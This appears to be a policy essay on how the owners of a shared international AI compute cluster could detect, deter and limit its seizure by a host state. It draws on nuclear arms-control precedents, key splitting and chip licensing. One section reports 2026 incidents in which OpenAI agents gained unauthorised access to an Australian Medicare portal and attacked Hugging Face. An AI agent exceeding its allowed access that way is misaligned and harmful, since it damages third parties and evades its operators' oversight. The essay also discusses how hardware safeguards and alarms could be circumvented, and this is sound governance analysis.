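Even very reliable sensors produce many false alarms if there are enough of them. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 tamper sensors and tests each one every hour, and each test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. The number of false alarms a day is

1,000 × 24 × 1/100,000 = 0.24

That is about one every four days, or 88 a year.

If a real seizure happened once in 50 years, the owners would see about 4,380 false alarms for every real one. The staff would soon learn to assume that an alarm was false, which would make them slow to respond to a real seizure.

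Hourly tests leave an average of half an hour between the start of a seizure and the next test, and someone could copy LongCat-2.0's weights in 21 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. Tests every minute would cut the average wait to half a minute, but at the same error rate they would produce more than 14 false alarms a day.

The owners could instead count an alarm only when two sensors go off in the same hour. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 sensors, and the chance that a given pair will both raise false alarms in the same hour is one in ten billion. The cluster would then have a false alarm about once every 2.3 years. However, this rule would miss more tampering. If tampering affects two sensors and each has a 90 percent chance of detecting it, at least one will do so 99 percent of the time, but both will only 81 percent of the time. The false alarm estimate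 also assumes that sensors fail independently, but a faulty software update could set off hundreds at once.

### Automatic shutdown or human confirmation

An automatic shutdown avoids the delay of human confirmation, but it also acts on false alarms. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, an automatic stop is worthwhile when

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a false stop

Automatic shutdown is justified only if the damage it prevents is more than 4,380 times the damage done by a false stop under the single-sensor rule, or about 22 times under the two-sensor rule. A seizure that led to a large cyber attack could easily do 22 times as much damage as a brief stop, so automatic shutdown is much easier to justify if the owners first reduce false alarms.

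The loss from a stop depends mostly on how long it lasts. If each of 88 false alarms a year halted the cluster for ten minutes, the owners would lose about 15 hours of computing. If each halt lasted a day while staff investigated, the owners would lose nearly a quarter of the year. The loss would be far greater if a shutdown destroyed equipment or erased the only copy of a model.

This favours an automatic pause that people can quickly reverse, with human confirmation required before any permanent action. The pause would cover the first minutes, when someone might copy the weights, and give the owners time to check cameras and telephone the site. It would fail if whoever seized the cluster could disable the device that enforced it, and whether they could depends on the cluster's design. Outsiders might also learn to trigger the sensors and stop the cluster whenever they liked.

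Suspected covert misuse allows a slower response. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious organisation or facility more closely, and finally use more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, they could demand that some or all of the cluster shut down during the investigation. This sequence makes sense for a training run that lasts months, but a 14-hour fine-tuning run might finish before inspectors receive the clarification they asked for.

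### How many owners must agree

Research on AI verification offers little guidance on who should make the decision. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves an international institution's powers, decision rules and response to violations to future work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* excludes enforcement from its scope.

A simple example shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose five states own a cluster and one of them hosts it. After a false alarm, each state has a 5 percent chance of voting to stop the cluster. In a real seizure, the host votes against stopping, and each of the other four has an 80 percent chance of recognising the danger and voting to stop the cluster in time.

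| Votes needed to stop the cluster | Chance of stopping after a false alarm | Chance of stopping a real seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Any one owner | 23 percent | Over 99 percent |
| A majority, or three of five | 0.1 percent | 82 percent |
| All owners except the host | Less than 0.001 percent | 41 percent |
| All five owners | Less than 0.001 percent | 0 |

If any one owner can stop the cluster, 88 false alarms a year would lead to about 20 mistaken shutdowns. An owner could also threaten to stop the cluster to get its way in an unrelated trade dispute. Requiring every owner to agree almost eliminates mistaken shutdowns, but lets the host veto the response if it seizes the cluster. Excluding the host removes that veto, but one hesitant or intimidated partner could still block action.

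Majority rule does well in this example, with about one mistaken shutdown every ten years. In practice, its result would depend on the owners' politics, because a host with two close allies among the five could always block a shutdown. The calculation also treats the owners' judgements as independent, although the owners would probably rely on the same sensors and, in an alliance, on much of the same intelligence.

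The rule could vary by action. Any one owner could be allowed to order a pause of a few hours, perhaps a limited number of times a year, and a majority could then extend it. Permanently disabling the machines might require the agreement of every owner except the host. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also recommends requiring several parties to approve enforcement built into hardware, because a single state with that power could abuse it.

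Belfield's allied project gives the partners no vote, so allies who wanted the power to stop the cluster would have to negotiate for that power before paying for the site.

### Two sets of delays from 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how long the steps can take when nobody has organised them in advance. In June, an agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, other agents in an internal OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

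| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | About 21 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | 23 September |

Hugging Face announced the attack within days, but identifying the source took longer. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that OpenAI's employees were unaware of their models' actions for several days. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, reports that the company took ten days to inform Hugging Face. Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw found during* (2026) gives the dates of the two public statements.

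OpenAI's technical report describes earlier signs of trouble with its agents, which behaved unexpectedly in May and caused an outage in early July. According to the report, safeguards the company uses in its public products would have flagged the July incident as unsafe. If so, a suitable alarm existed but was not in use where the agents were running.

In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the incident. The company found it about eight weeks after it happened, through a review of past agent activity, and took another four weeks to notify the government.

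The government's delays are better documented, because it later released almost 100 pages of messages. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's email reached a public mailbox for security tips at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. The following Monday, they began checking whether the vulnerability was real. The agency reported the incident to Australia's national cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

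These delays are imperfect evidence about a hostile seizure. In both cases the company could stop its own agents, search its own records and tell the truth about what it found. A government that had seized a cluster would keep it running, withhold the records and lie about its use, so confirming what it was doing could take much longer. But the seizure would be obvious on the first day, whereas the Medicare incident stayed hidden for weeks. Firms and governments also move more slowly when the damage seems small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor", and ministers would probably have heard sooner about a captured frontier cluster.

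The nine days are probably better evidence about the owners' own governments than about a seizer. An email sat in a mailbox, a weekend passed, and officials informed one another in turn. The owners could avoid much of this delay by sending alarms to duty officers who are available at all hours and already have authority to order a pause. They could hold unannounced drills, including at weekends, to measure how long the whole process takes.

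## What sanctions and retaliation can still deter

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), the American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that deterrence requires a potential violator to fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. Governments were then debating a ban on nuclear tests, and they argued mostly about how to detect secret ones. Iklé thought this neglected what would happen after a violation was detected. In his January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* essay "After Detection—What?", he warned that even very reliable inspection will not deter a nation that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

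Whoever seizes an AI cluster could try all three ways of escaping the consequences. They could discourage the other owners from retaliating by threatening to attack their power grids with the model, get around sanctions by smuggling in chips, and absorb any remaining losses.

Iklé distinguished restorative measures from punitive ones. A restorative measure puts the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by letting it resume its own tests. Iklé expected such measures to deter poorly, because a cheat gains if undetected and loses nothing if caught. A punitive measure leaves the cheat worse off than if it had complied, but the injured country also has to spend more on defence and risk an arms race.

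The owners of a seized cluster may be unable to regain the position they held before. They might retake the building or pay for another, but they could not recall model weights that had been copied. Any deterrence would therefore have to come mostly from the threat of punishment.

Iklé expected political and economic sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and to weaken as the injured countries turned to other priorities. Roberts, writing forty years later, adds that agreements with many members have a further weakness, because a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian members in Iraq's. By contrast, seizing a shared cluster would injure every other owner at once and leave little room to dispute the evidence. But the owners might not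 be free to retaliate. In Belfield's allied project, the host would be the United States, which many of the other owners rely on for their defence.

### How long governments have taken to respond

The main nuclear cases give a wide range of response times:

| Case | Starting event | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, from disclosure | August 2002: an opposition group reveals sites near Natanz and Arak | 23 December 2006: first Security Council sanctions | Four years and four months |
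| Iran, from the formal finding | 24 September 2005: the IAEA Board finds non-compliance | 23 December 2006: the same sanctions | 15 months |
| North Korea, from withdrawal | 10 January 2003: it announces that it is leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 14 October 2006: sanctions for its nuclear test | Three years and nine months |
| North Korea, from the test | 9 October 2006: first nuclear test | 14 October 2006: the same sanctions | Five days |
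| Iran, snapback | 28 August 2025: three European governments trigger the procedure | 27 September 2025: earlier UN sanctions return | 30 days |
| Iran, second referral | 12 June 2025: the IAEA Board finds non-compliance | 9 September 2026: the Board reports Iran to the Council | 15 months, without new sanctions |

The first Iranian case took so long partly because governments chose to negotiate. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023*, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003 and again in November 2004, when the IAEA Board decided in return not to refer Iran to the Security Council. The 15 months after the finding of non-compliance better show how slow the formal procedure was. Iran also advanced its program in those months, announcing in April 2006, two months after the Board had referred it to the Council, that it had enriched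 uranium for the first time.

North Korea had a nuclear bomb before the UN Security Council imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022* records that North Korea ordered inspectors out on 27 December 2002, as it did again in 2009. The IAEA Board reported the country to the Security Council 33 days after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korean officials later told American visitors that by June 2003 the country had reprocessed all 8,000 spent fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor. The Council restricted missile-related trade in July 2006, after a series of missile launches, but imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after the nuclear test that October. It did so within five days of the test, so it can act quickly when the evidence is plain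 and no permanent member objects.

The snapback procedure was meant to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of UN sanctions on Iran. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* explains that, under the resolution endorsing the 2015 Iran deal, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to continue the relief. After a complaint, a permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing continued relief. The resolution to continue the relief failed on 19 September 2025, and the sanctions returned eight days later.

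The German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025) also shows the procedure's weaknesses. Britain, France and Germany say Iran had exceeded the deal's limits since 2019, so they waited about six years to use a penalty that took 30 days to impose. They spent much of that time trying to save the deal. Iran disputes the legal basis for the restored sanctions, which gives governments friendly to it a reason to ignore them.

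The Board found Iran non-compliant in 2005 and reported it to the Council 133 days later, in 2006. After the 2025 finding, the report took 454 days, until 2026. The 2025 finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites that, as Murphy reports, the agency had already spent years investigating. According to NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, the referral imposes no sanctions by itself. Khaleej Times quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calling it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would probably block further action.

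The same problem arises with chemical weapons. Wasil writes that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the chemical weapons treaty, but opposition in the Security Council blocked stricter measures. If the host of a shared cluster held a veto, or had an ally that did, the other owners would have to impose sanctions without the Council.

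### Too slow to interrupt a seizure

Sanctions can interrupt a violation by cutting off something the violator still needs to complete it. This can work against a state that still has to import centrifuge parts, but not against someone who seizes a cluster with a finished model and can run it within a day. Even if the owners triggered a 30-day procedure within the first hour, it would end about 29 days after the model could be running.

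Longer projects leave time for sanctions to begin, but not necessarily to have much effect. In January 2012 the European Union decided to ban imports of Iranian oil, one of its harshest sanctions, and the ban started on 1 July. Iran signed an interim agreement limiting its nuclear programme almost 17 months later, on 24 November 2013. It had also elected a new president in June 2013 who wanted serious negotiations, so the sanctions do not fully explain the agreement. Training a Grok 4-sized model on 100,000 H100s would take 5 to 11 months, so it could be finished before comparable economic pressure influenced anyone's decisions.

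Sanctions can deter a government from seizing a cluster even if they take effect long afterwards, just as the prospect of prison can deter a burglar. Cochran's point that a month is too short for diplomacy is a serious objection to relying on sanctions to stop a bomb, but not to using them to punish a government for building one. For the threat to work, the host has to believe, before it seizes the cluster, that the punishment will come and will still hurt.

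### When success protects the seizer

A threat of punishment deters a seizure if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

p × L > s × G

Here p is the probability that the owners carry out the punishment, L is the loss it causes the seizer, s is the probability that the seizure succeeds and G is the value of success.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the host state and has a 60 percent chance, while a failed attempt gains nothing. The expected gain is 60. The other owners threaten a penalty of 150, and the host thinks there is an 80 percent chance they will impose it. The expected loss is 0.8 × 150, or 120, so the host leaves the cluster alone.

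Now suppose that a successful seizure makes the host immune to punishment, perhaps because the model gives it such powerful cyber weapons that nobody dares to retaliate. The host can then be penalized only if the seizure fails, which has a 40 percent chance. Its expected loss falls to 0.4 × 0.8 × 150, or 48, which is less than 60, so the same threat no longer deters it.

A larger penalty could make up for this if the chance of success were modest. In the example, it would have to exceed 187.5. But if the host had a 90 percent chance of success, the penalty would have to exceed 1,125, ten times the amount needed without immunity. The owners are unlikely to find a penalty more than eleven times as large as what the host hopes to gain.

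Partial immunity weakens deterrence less than full immunity does. With the original figures, the threat still deters unless the host believes success would give it more than a five in six chance of escaping punishment. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how complete the seizer expects its advantage to be. North Korea's bomb presumably made an invasion less likely, but the Security Council still tightened sanctions within a week of the test. A seized model would probably need months to produce a lasting advantage, so the other owners would have time to impose penalties. But a leader who wrongly believed that the model would make the country invulnerable would still seize the cluster.

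Threats from abroad might add little deterrence for a faction that may already face prison if it fails and may control the courts if it succeeds. Sanctions on the whole country would fall mainly on other people. The other owners would do more to deter the faction by lowering its chance of success.

The example also assumes that the host takes the owners' threat seriously. If the host put the chance of punishment below 40 percent, the threat would fail even without immunity. A host government that had watched the Security Council deal with Iran might well put the chance lower than that.

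### Penalties that need no further vote

The owners could make punishment more likely by agreeing on it before any seizure and arranging for it to start automatically. This would also help with Iklé's problem of discouragement, because a seizer with a dangerous model could frighten individual governments out of voting for sanctions but would find it harder to prevent penalties that needed no further vote.

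Freezing assets is the quickest option. In September 2005 the US Treasury named a bank in Macau, Banco Delta Asia, as a money-laundering concern, which froze about $25 million of North Korean funds. The sum was small for a government, yet at talks that November the North Korean delegation discussed almost nothing but the freeze. In March 2007 North Korea's negotiators flew home and refused to continue until they got the money. That June, North Korea confirmed that it had received the funds and would begin shutting down its Yongbyon reactor, and the IAEA verified the shutdown in July.

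That is some evidence that a freeze can hurt out of proportion to its size when the money matters to a country's rulers, but poor evidence that it can stop anything quickly. North Korea tested a bomb almost 13 months after the freeze, and the shutdown came after 22 months, as part of a deal that also gave the country fuel oil.

The owners of a cluster could go further and require each host to leave a deposit with a bank in another country, which the host would forfeit if it seized the cluster, but the size of the deposit would be hard to agree on. A cluster's 100,000 H100s might cost $3 billion, so a deposit of that amount would only repay the other owners for the chips. Iklé expected restorative measures of this kind to deter poorly. To punish the host, the deposit would need to exceed everything the host hoped to gain from the seizure, including from using the model, and few governments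 would leave that much money abroad.

Cutting off the supply of chips would take much longer to hurt. At the typical failure rate, a cluster without replacements would lose only 9 to 11 percent of its chips in a year, even if every failure destroyed a chip. Obsolescence would matter more. If the largest data centres keep growing at their recent pace, a cluster that began as the world's largest but could not expand would be half the size of the largest after seven months, and a quarter after 14.

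The threat would also depend on which country hosted the cluster. Taiwan and the Netherlands could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips and chip-making machines, but Taiwan would hesitate to cut off the United States. Nvidia is an American company, and the US government could order it to keep supplying an American cluster regardless of its contracts.

Withdrawing software support would take effect the same day, but installed software keeps running without updates. A seizer that only wanted to run a finished model might not notice any effect for weeks or months. One training a new model could have problems sooner, because even Meta's engineers, who had full knowledge of their own system, needed hours or days to trace each of its hardest faults.

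| Penalty agreed in advance | Time until it takes effect | Time until it hurts the seizer | Effect on a model already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen or forfeited assets | Hours to a day | Days if a faction needs the money to pay people; months for a government with reserves | None |
| Ended chip supply | A day, apart from deliveries already on their way | About seven months or more | Almost none in the first year |
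| Withdrawn software support | A day | Days for a large training run; weeks to months otherwise | None at first |

These times are rough estimates that assume banks and suppliers obey at once. The owners' governments would need to have laws requiring this already in place, because a company with staff in the host state might otherwise wait for its lawyers or give in to threats.

The trigger for a penalty needs to be designed as carefully as the penalty itself. Europe's six-year wait shows that a penalty is hardly automatic if someone must first make a difficult decision to start it. The owners could agree that penalties begin once their staff and connections have been shut out for 24 hours, and continue unless a majority votes to lift them. As with an automatic pause of the cluster, only reversible steps should start without confirmation, so forfeiting the deposit would have to wait for it.

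Imposing every penalty on the first day would also be a mistake, because a seizer that has already suffered them all has no reason to stop short of copying the weights or launching an attack. The owners could reserve the heaviest penalties for those acts and promise to lift others if the host returned the cluster. This would reduce the penalty for the seizure itself, but it would give the owners something to bargain with afterwards.

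### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a faster kind of threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if a rival is close to building an AI far more powerful than anyone else's, a state's survival is in danger whether the rival loses control of the AI or keeps control and can use it against the state. They conclude that states will disable such projects rather than wait, and that expecting this gives each state a reason not to start one. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

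The threatened actions include covert sabotage, open cyber attacks and physical strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the proposal treats physical strikes as a last resort, which partly answers the worry that it would lead to war. It also points out that the proposal is attractive because mutual deterrence would slow both sides, whereas in a race each side speeds up because the other does.

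*Against racing to AGI* objects that large, state-backed projects may learn to resist cyber attacks and other sabotage. Deterrence that began with threats to sabotage training runs would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A host that expected sabotage would have strong reason to harden its cluster against it.

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the scheme needs projects secure enough to keep a model from terrorists, but not so secure that rival states can't see their progress and interfere. They think projects probably meet this condition while frontier training requires many thousands of chips, but warn that this may not last. They rate the risk of war under such a regime as high and its stability as ambiguous. They work for MIRI and favour an international halt to frontier AI, so they are judging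 a rival plan, but they credit it with slowing AI development and needing little cooperation.

Hidden sites are less of a problem for the owners of a shared cluster than for rival states, because the owners know where the building is, what software it runs and how its power and cooling work. A seizer that needs months to train a new model would be vulnerable to sabotage throughout, since even a small undetected fault can ruin a long run. The threat of sabotage could therefore deter a seizure, and carrying it out could interrupt the training.

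The threat of sabotage is much weaker if the cluster holds a finished model, because somebody could copy the weights in minutes, before the owners had agreed on a response. Supporters of sabotage can fairly reply that it would still limit how many copies of the model the cluster could run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could run about 3,100 copies of a model the size of LongCat-2.0. Destroying 99.9 percent of the chips would cut that to three, and building a replacement would take months.

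The risk of escalation may be the harder objection to threatening an attack, and how serious it is depends on the host. The owners could credibly threaten a small state, or a faction whose own government had asked for help. Hardly anyone would believe that European allies would bomb a data centre in the United States. A physical attack on a great power would be reckless because of its nuclear weapons, and a cyber attack risks retaliation against countries that may depend on the host for their own computing.

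### What force achieved in Iran

Israel and the United States have used both sabotage and air strikes against nuclear programmes, with uneven results. In September 2010 a security expert identified the Stuxnet computer virus as an attack on an Iranian nuclear site, probably the enrichment plant at Natanz. Nine months later Iran announced that it would triple its production of 20 percent enriched uranium and move the work to Fordow, inside a mountain. The virus may have delayed Iran, but it did not persuade the country to stop.

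Israel had more success in Syria, where an air strike in September 2007 destroyed what American officials later described as a nearly completed reactor. A reactor that has never run has made no plutonium, so there was nothing dangerous to move elsewhere. It would be similar to strike a seized cluster before it had trained a dangerous model. Once the site held finished weights, which could be moved, the case would be closer to Iran's.

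According to the Arms Control Association, the strikes of June 2025 destroyed Iran's known workshops for making centrifuges, and the IAEA and American intelligence judged that Fordow no longer worked. If American intelligence estimates are right, the strikes added roughly half a year to the time Iran needed to build a bomb.

The bombing did not remove Iran's uranium. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly told Congress that the uranium stored at Isfahan was too deep for the largest American conventional bomb to reach, so the United States attacked the tunnel entrances. Iran could also have moved material in the eight days before the strike on Fordow, though nobody outside Iran seems to know whether it did. Iran still had engineers who could build more centrifuges, and probably some of its existing centrifuges.

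The two countries attacked again less than nine months after the first campaign began. The Arms Control Association's account of the opening days in 2026 describes a strike on Natanz that seemed intended to block access to the site. The attackers had apparently not struck Pickaxe, a nearby construction site that may be deeper than Fordow. After two months, the second war had not lengthened the American estimate any further.

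President Trump suggested sending special forces to seize Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. The Arms Control Association thought this would put troops at great risk, perhaps at several sites, and would still leave Iran with uranium enriched to lower levels and the knowledge to use it. A raid could also make it harder for inspectors to account for the material later. Retaking a cluster by force would be similarly incomplete, since the owners would recover the machines but not any copies of the weights.

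The strikes on Iran have severely limited inspection. Hürriyet Daily News reports that by the autumn of 2026, inspectors who had once visited Iran's facilities almost daily could visit only the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation", and Iran's representative in Vienna argued that wartime conditions prevented his country from preparing the information the agency wanted. The strikes thus gave Iran a reason, or an excuse, for not providing it. They may also have given more influence to Iranians who want a bomb to prevent further attacks.

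If the owners of a seized cluster struck it, they would lose less access for inspection, because the seizer would already have shut them out. But the strike could destroy the records of which jobs had run and where data had gone. The owners might then have stopped most of the misuse but be unable to find out whether anyone had copied the model.

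## Designing a shared cluster so that seizure yields little

If someone who seizes the cluster can run a dangerous model within hours, the other owners cannot rely on a response that begins after the takeover. They would need to build protection into the facility beforehand. This approach, called denial by design, means building a facility so that it stops working, or holds little of use, once somebody shuts a partner out. The closest precedent is a plan for an enrichment plant in Iran.

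### Centrifuges that would wreck themselves

Sir John Thomson was a retired British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden had been an analyst for the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. Their 2006 paper, *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements*, proposed an enrichment plant on Iranian soil that Iran and Western governments would own and run together. Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment to the partnership and promise not to enrich uranium anywhere else. The partnership would also lease Urenco centrifuges, eventually about 50,000.

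*Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*, published in The Forward, describes safeguards for a multilateral enrichment plant in Iran. Foreigners would make up most of every shift and hold the key management posts. Opaque casings would hide the sensitive parts of the Urenco machines, and only Urenco's nationals could handle them. The centrifuges would also contain self-destruct mechanisms to "deter and spoil expropriation".

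*Forden and Thomson in JIR* (Lewis, 2006) quotes the pair's explanation of how such a mechanism might work. The bearing at the bottom of Urenco's T-21 centrifuge is extremely hard to make. Operators usually leave the rotors running permanently, because it is difficult to bring them back up to speed. Designers could therefore make the bearing break whenever a rotor stopped, which would happen if someone seized the plant and shut the machines down to reconfigure it for making bomb material. They could also make the whole rotor smash into its casing. Forden and Thomson thought Iran would then need many years of development work before it could use the centrifuges.

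The mechanism would have had to work very reliably, because the planned plant could in theory have made enough weapon-grade uranium for two or three bombs a day. Its capacity was to be five million separative work units a year, or about 13,700 a day, and producing one bomb's worth from natural uranium takes about 5,360 units.

A bearing that breaks only when the rotor stops would also fail to prevent some misuse of a seized centrifuge plant. Glaser's simulations showed that a plant with a stock of enriched uranium can bring it to weapon grade by passing it repeatedly through unaltered cascades. Whoever seized the plant could probably do this without stopping the rotors.

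Dalnoki-Veress (2014), in *Ferenc on a 2-Stage Iran Deal*, suggested a trigger that would close this gap. Sensors on the pipes would measure the gas's enrichment, and if this rose above a set level, an extra circuit would crash the centrifuge rotors. Tampering with the equipment's seals would also cause damage. He acknowledged that this could lead to "very costly mistakes". The Stuxnet virus, which by his account destroyed a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, showed that an outsider can wreck centrifuges without explosives.

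Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, objected in Arms Control Wonk's *Centrifuges & Limited Enrichment* (2006) that Iran could nationalise the plant, throw out the inspectors and start making highly enriched uranium. He called the self-destruct mechanisms "too clever by half" and asked for a real example of a large industrial facility that had them. The chip industry may now provide a partial example, since ASML can reportedly disable its most advanced chip-making machines in Taiwan remotely if China invades.

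Thomson and Forden accepted that Iran could seize the plant, but thought it unlikely because a seizure would reveal that Iran wanted a bomb, and powerful governments could retaliate before it had built and tested one. This argument is much weaker for an AI cluster, where whoever seized it might be vulnerable to retaliation for only hours.

Nobody built the plant, but in 2025 American negotiators reportedly offered Iran something similar, a regional enrichment consortium. Richard Nephew and Patrick Clawson responded in The Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*. They advised the United States to assume that Iran could seize and use any centrifuges on its soil, whatever financial, political or legal restrictions applied and whoever initially controlled them. They also warned that Iran could take foreign inspectors hostage and use them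 as human shields. Their advice shows why foreign staff are a poor substitute for a self-destruct mechanism, but it does not settle whether such a mechanism would work, because their list of restrictions leaves out technical ones.

### Nuclear weapons that need a code

The United States has long used coded locks to protect nuclear weapons stored in other countries. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for American weapons assigned to NATO, partly because an ally or a rogue unit might try to take one. The lock is inside the weapon and prevents anyone from arming it without a code kept elsewhere. Later versions lock up after several wrong attempts.

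Requiring a code to use a weapon matters when a faction threatens the site where it is stored. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base, where analysts believe the United States stored about 50 nuclear bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander as a suspected plotter. Plotters who reached the bombs would still have needed the codes to use them.

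Ukraine is a closer parallel to a host state. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, but Moscow controlled the codes. Ukraine also had engineers who had built some of the missiles and might have found a way around the controls with enough time. Ukraine transferred the last of the warheads to Russia in 1996, so nobody found out how long that would have taken.

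A coded lock on a nuclear weapon does not protect the metal inside, and someone who managed to take the weapon apart could use that metal in another one. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state needs only 7 to 10 days to make weapon parts from metal. Locks on AI chips have a similar limitation, because someone who seizes a cluster and manages to copy the model weights can run them on other chips.

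### Splitting the key to the weights

The owners can make copied weights useless by encrypting them and dividing the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose five owners want any three of them to be able to recover the key. They choose a quadratic formula whose value at zero is the key, such as

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

Here the key is 7. The first owner receives f(1) = 10, the second receives f(2) = 15, the third receives f(3) = 22, and so on. Any three of these points determine the quadratic, so three owners can work out the key. Two owners learn nothing, because for every possible key there is a quadratic that passes through their two points. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic based on remainders.

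A host that seized the cluster with only its own share of the key would have to guess the whole key. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 10²⁰ operations a second at its peak. Even if each operation could test one key, trying every possible 128-bit key would take about 100 billion years. The host would do better to look for a readable copy of the weights.

A decrypted copy of the weights exists whenever the model is running, because chips cannot ordinarily calculate with encrypted weights. Splitting the key therefore protects a model in storage much better than one in use. To protect a running model, the owners would have to stop the host from reading the chips' memory.

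*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the weights before they left the enclosure so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret data, including the device's own keys. It could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the chip permanently.

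If this worked, a seizer might still use a model that was already running, but could not copy its weights in readable form or remove its safeguards. The owners could limit that use by making the chips erase their keys after a set time. Restoring the keys would require at least three of the five owners.

Parts of this system already exist. Chip makers sell "confidential computing", which encrypts data and protects it from whoever runs the machine. In April 2025, according to Petrie and colleagues, the versions for AI chips did not yet cover jobs that use several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would. This was a serious gap because a model the size of LongCat-2.0 needs at least 20 H100s. Amazon was also working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers.

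Petrie and colleagues expected that American export controls and companies' desire to protect their models would drive further development. A US rule announced in January 2025 would have required strong security at some foreign data centres running controlled models. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, so progress now depends more on what companies are willing to pay for.

Encryption doesn't help if somebody has already copied the weights. The people who train a model may have access to readable weights before the owners divide the key, and a host planning a seizure could save a copy then. A flaw in one protected device could also be enough to release a model. The key-splitting rule can fail if the host persuades two allies among the five owners to hand over their shares.

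Requiring all five shares would prevent that but would make it easier to lose the model by accident. If each owner had a 1 percent chance of losing its share in a given year, a key that required all five would become unrecoverable about once in 20 years. A key that required any three would become unrecoverable about once in 100,000 years, if the owners' losses were independent.

### Chips that need a new licence

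Under offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it has a valid licence from someone outside the facility. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator gets a new licence.

In the design described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), the chip verifies its firmware (its built-in software) when it starts and looks for an unused licence with a valid digital signature. It records the licence's number so that it can't be reused. It then counts its clock cycles, the regular ticks that time its operations, and halts when it reaches the licence's limit.

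Suppose the owners of a shared cluster issue every chip a new licence every 24 hours. Each licence would allow about 150 trillion clock cycles, enough for a day at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Someone who seized the cluster just after a renewal could use it at full speed for one day, while someone who seized it at a random moment would have 12 hours on average.

Whoever seized the cluster could do a great deal of damage in the day before the licences expired. They could run thousands of copies of a model or finish a short fine-tuning job. In AISI's hardest test, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over the simulated company network. The time limit would hinder long training runs much more. On 100,000 H100s, a day would complete about a sixth of a GPT-4-sized run and less than 1 percent of a Grok 4-sized run.

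If the seizer then needed three months to defeat the lock, the other owners would again have about as long to respond as in many nuclear cases. A response that took eight days would leave about 82 days to spare. The other owners could cut off the power, negotiate, or complete a 30-day sanctions procedure before the cluster could work again. But the licence would not have prevented the first day's use, so a seizer who had copied readable weights could continue with only a few dozen unlocked chips elsewhere.

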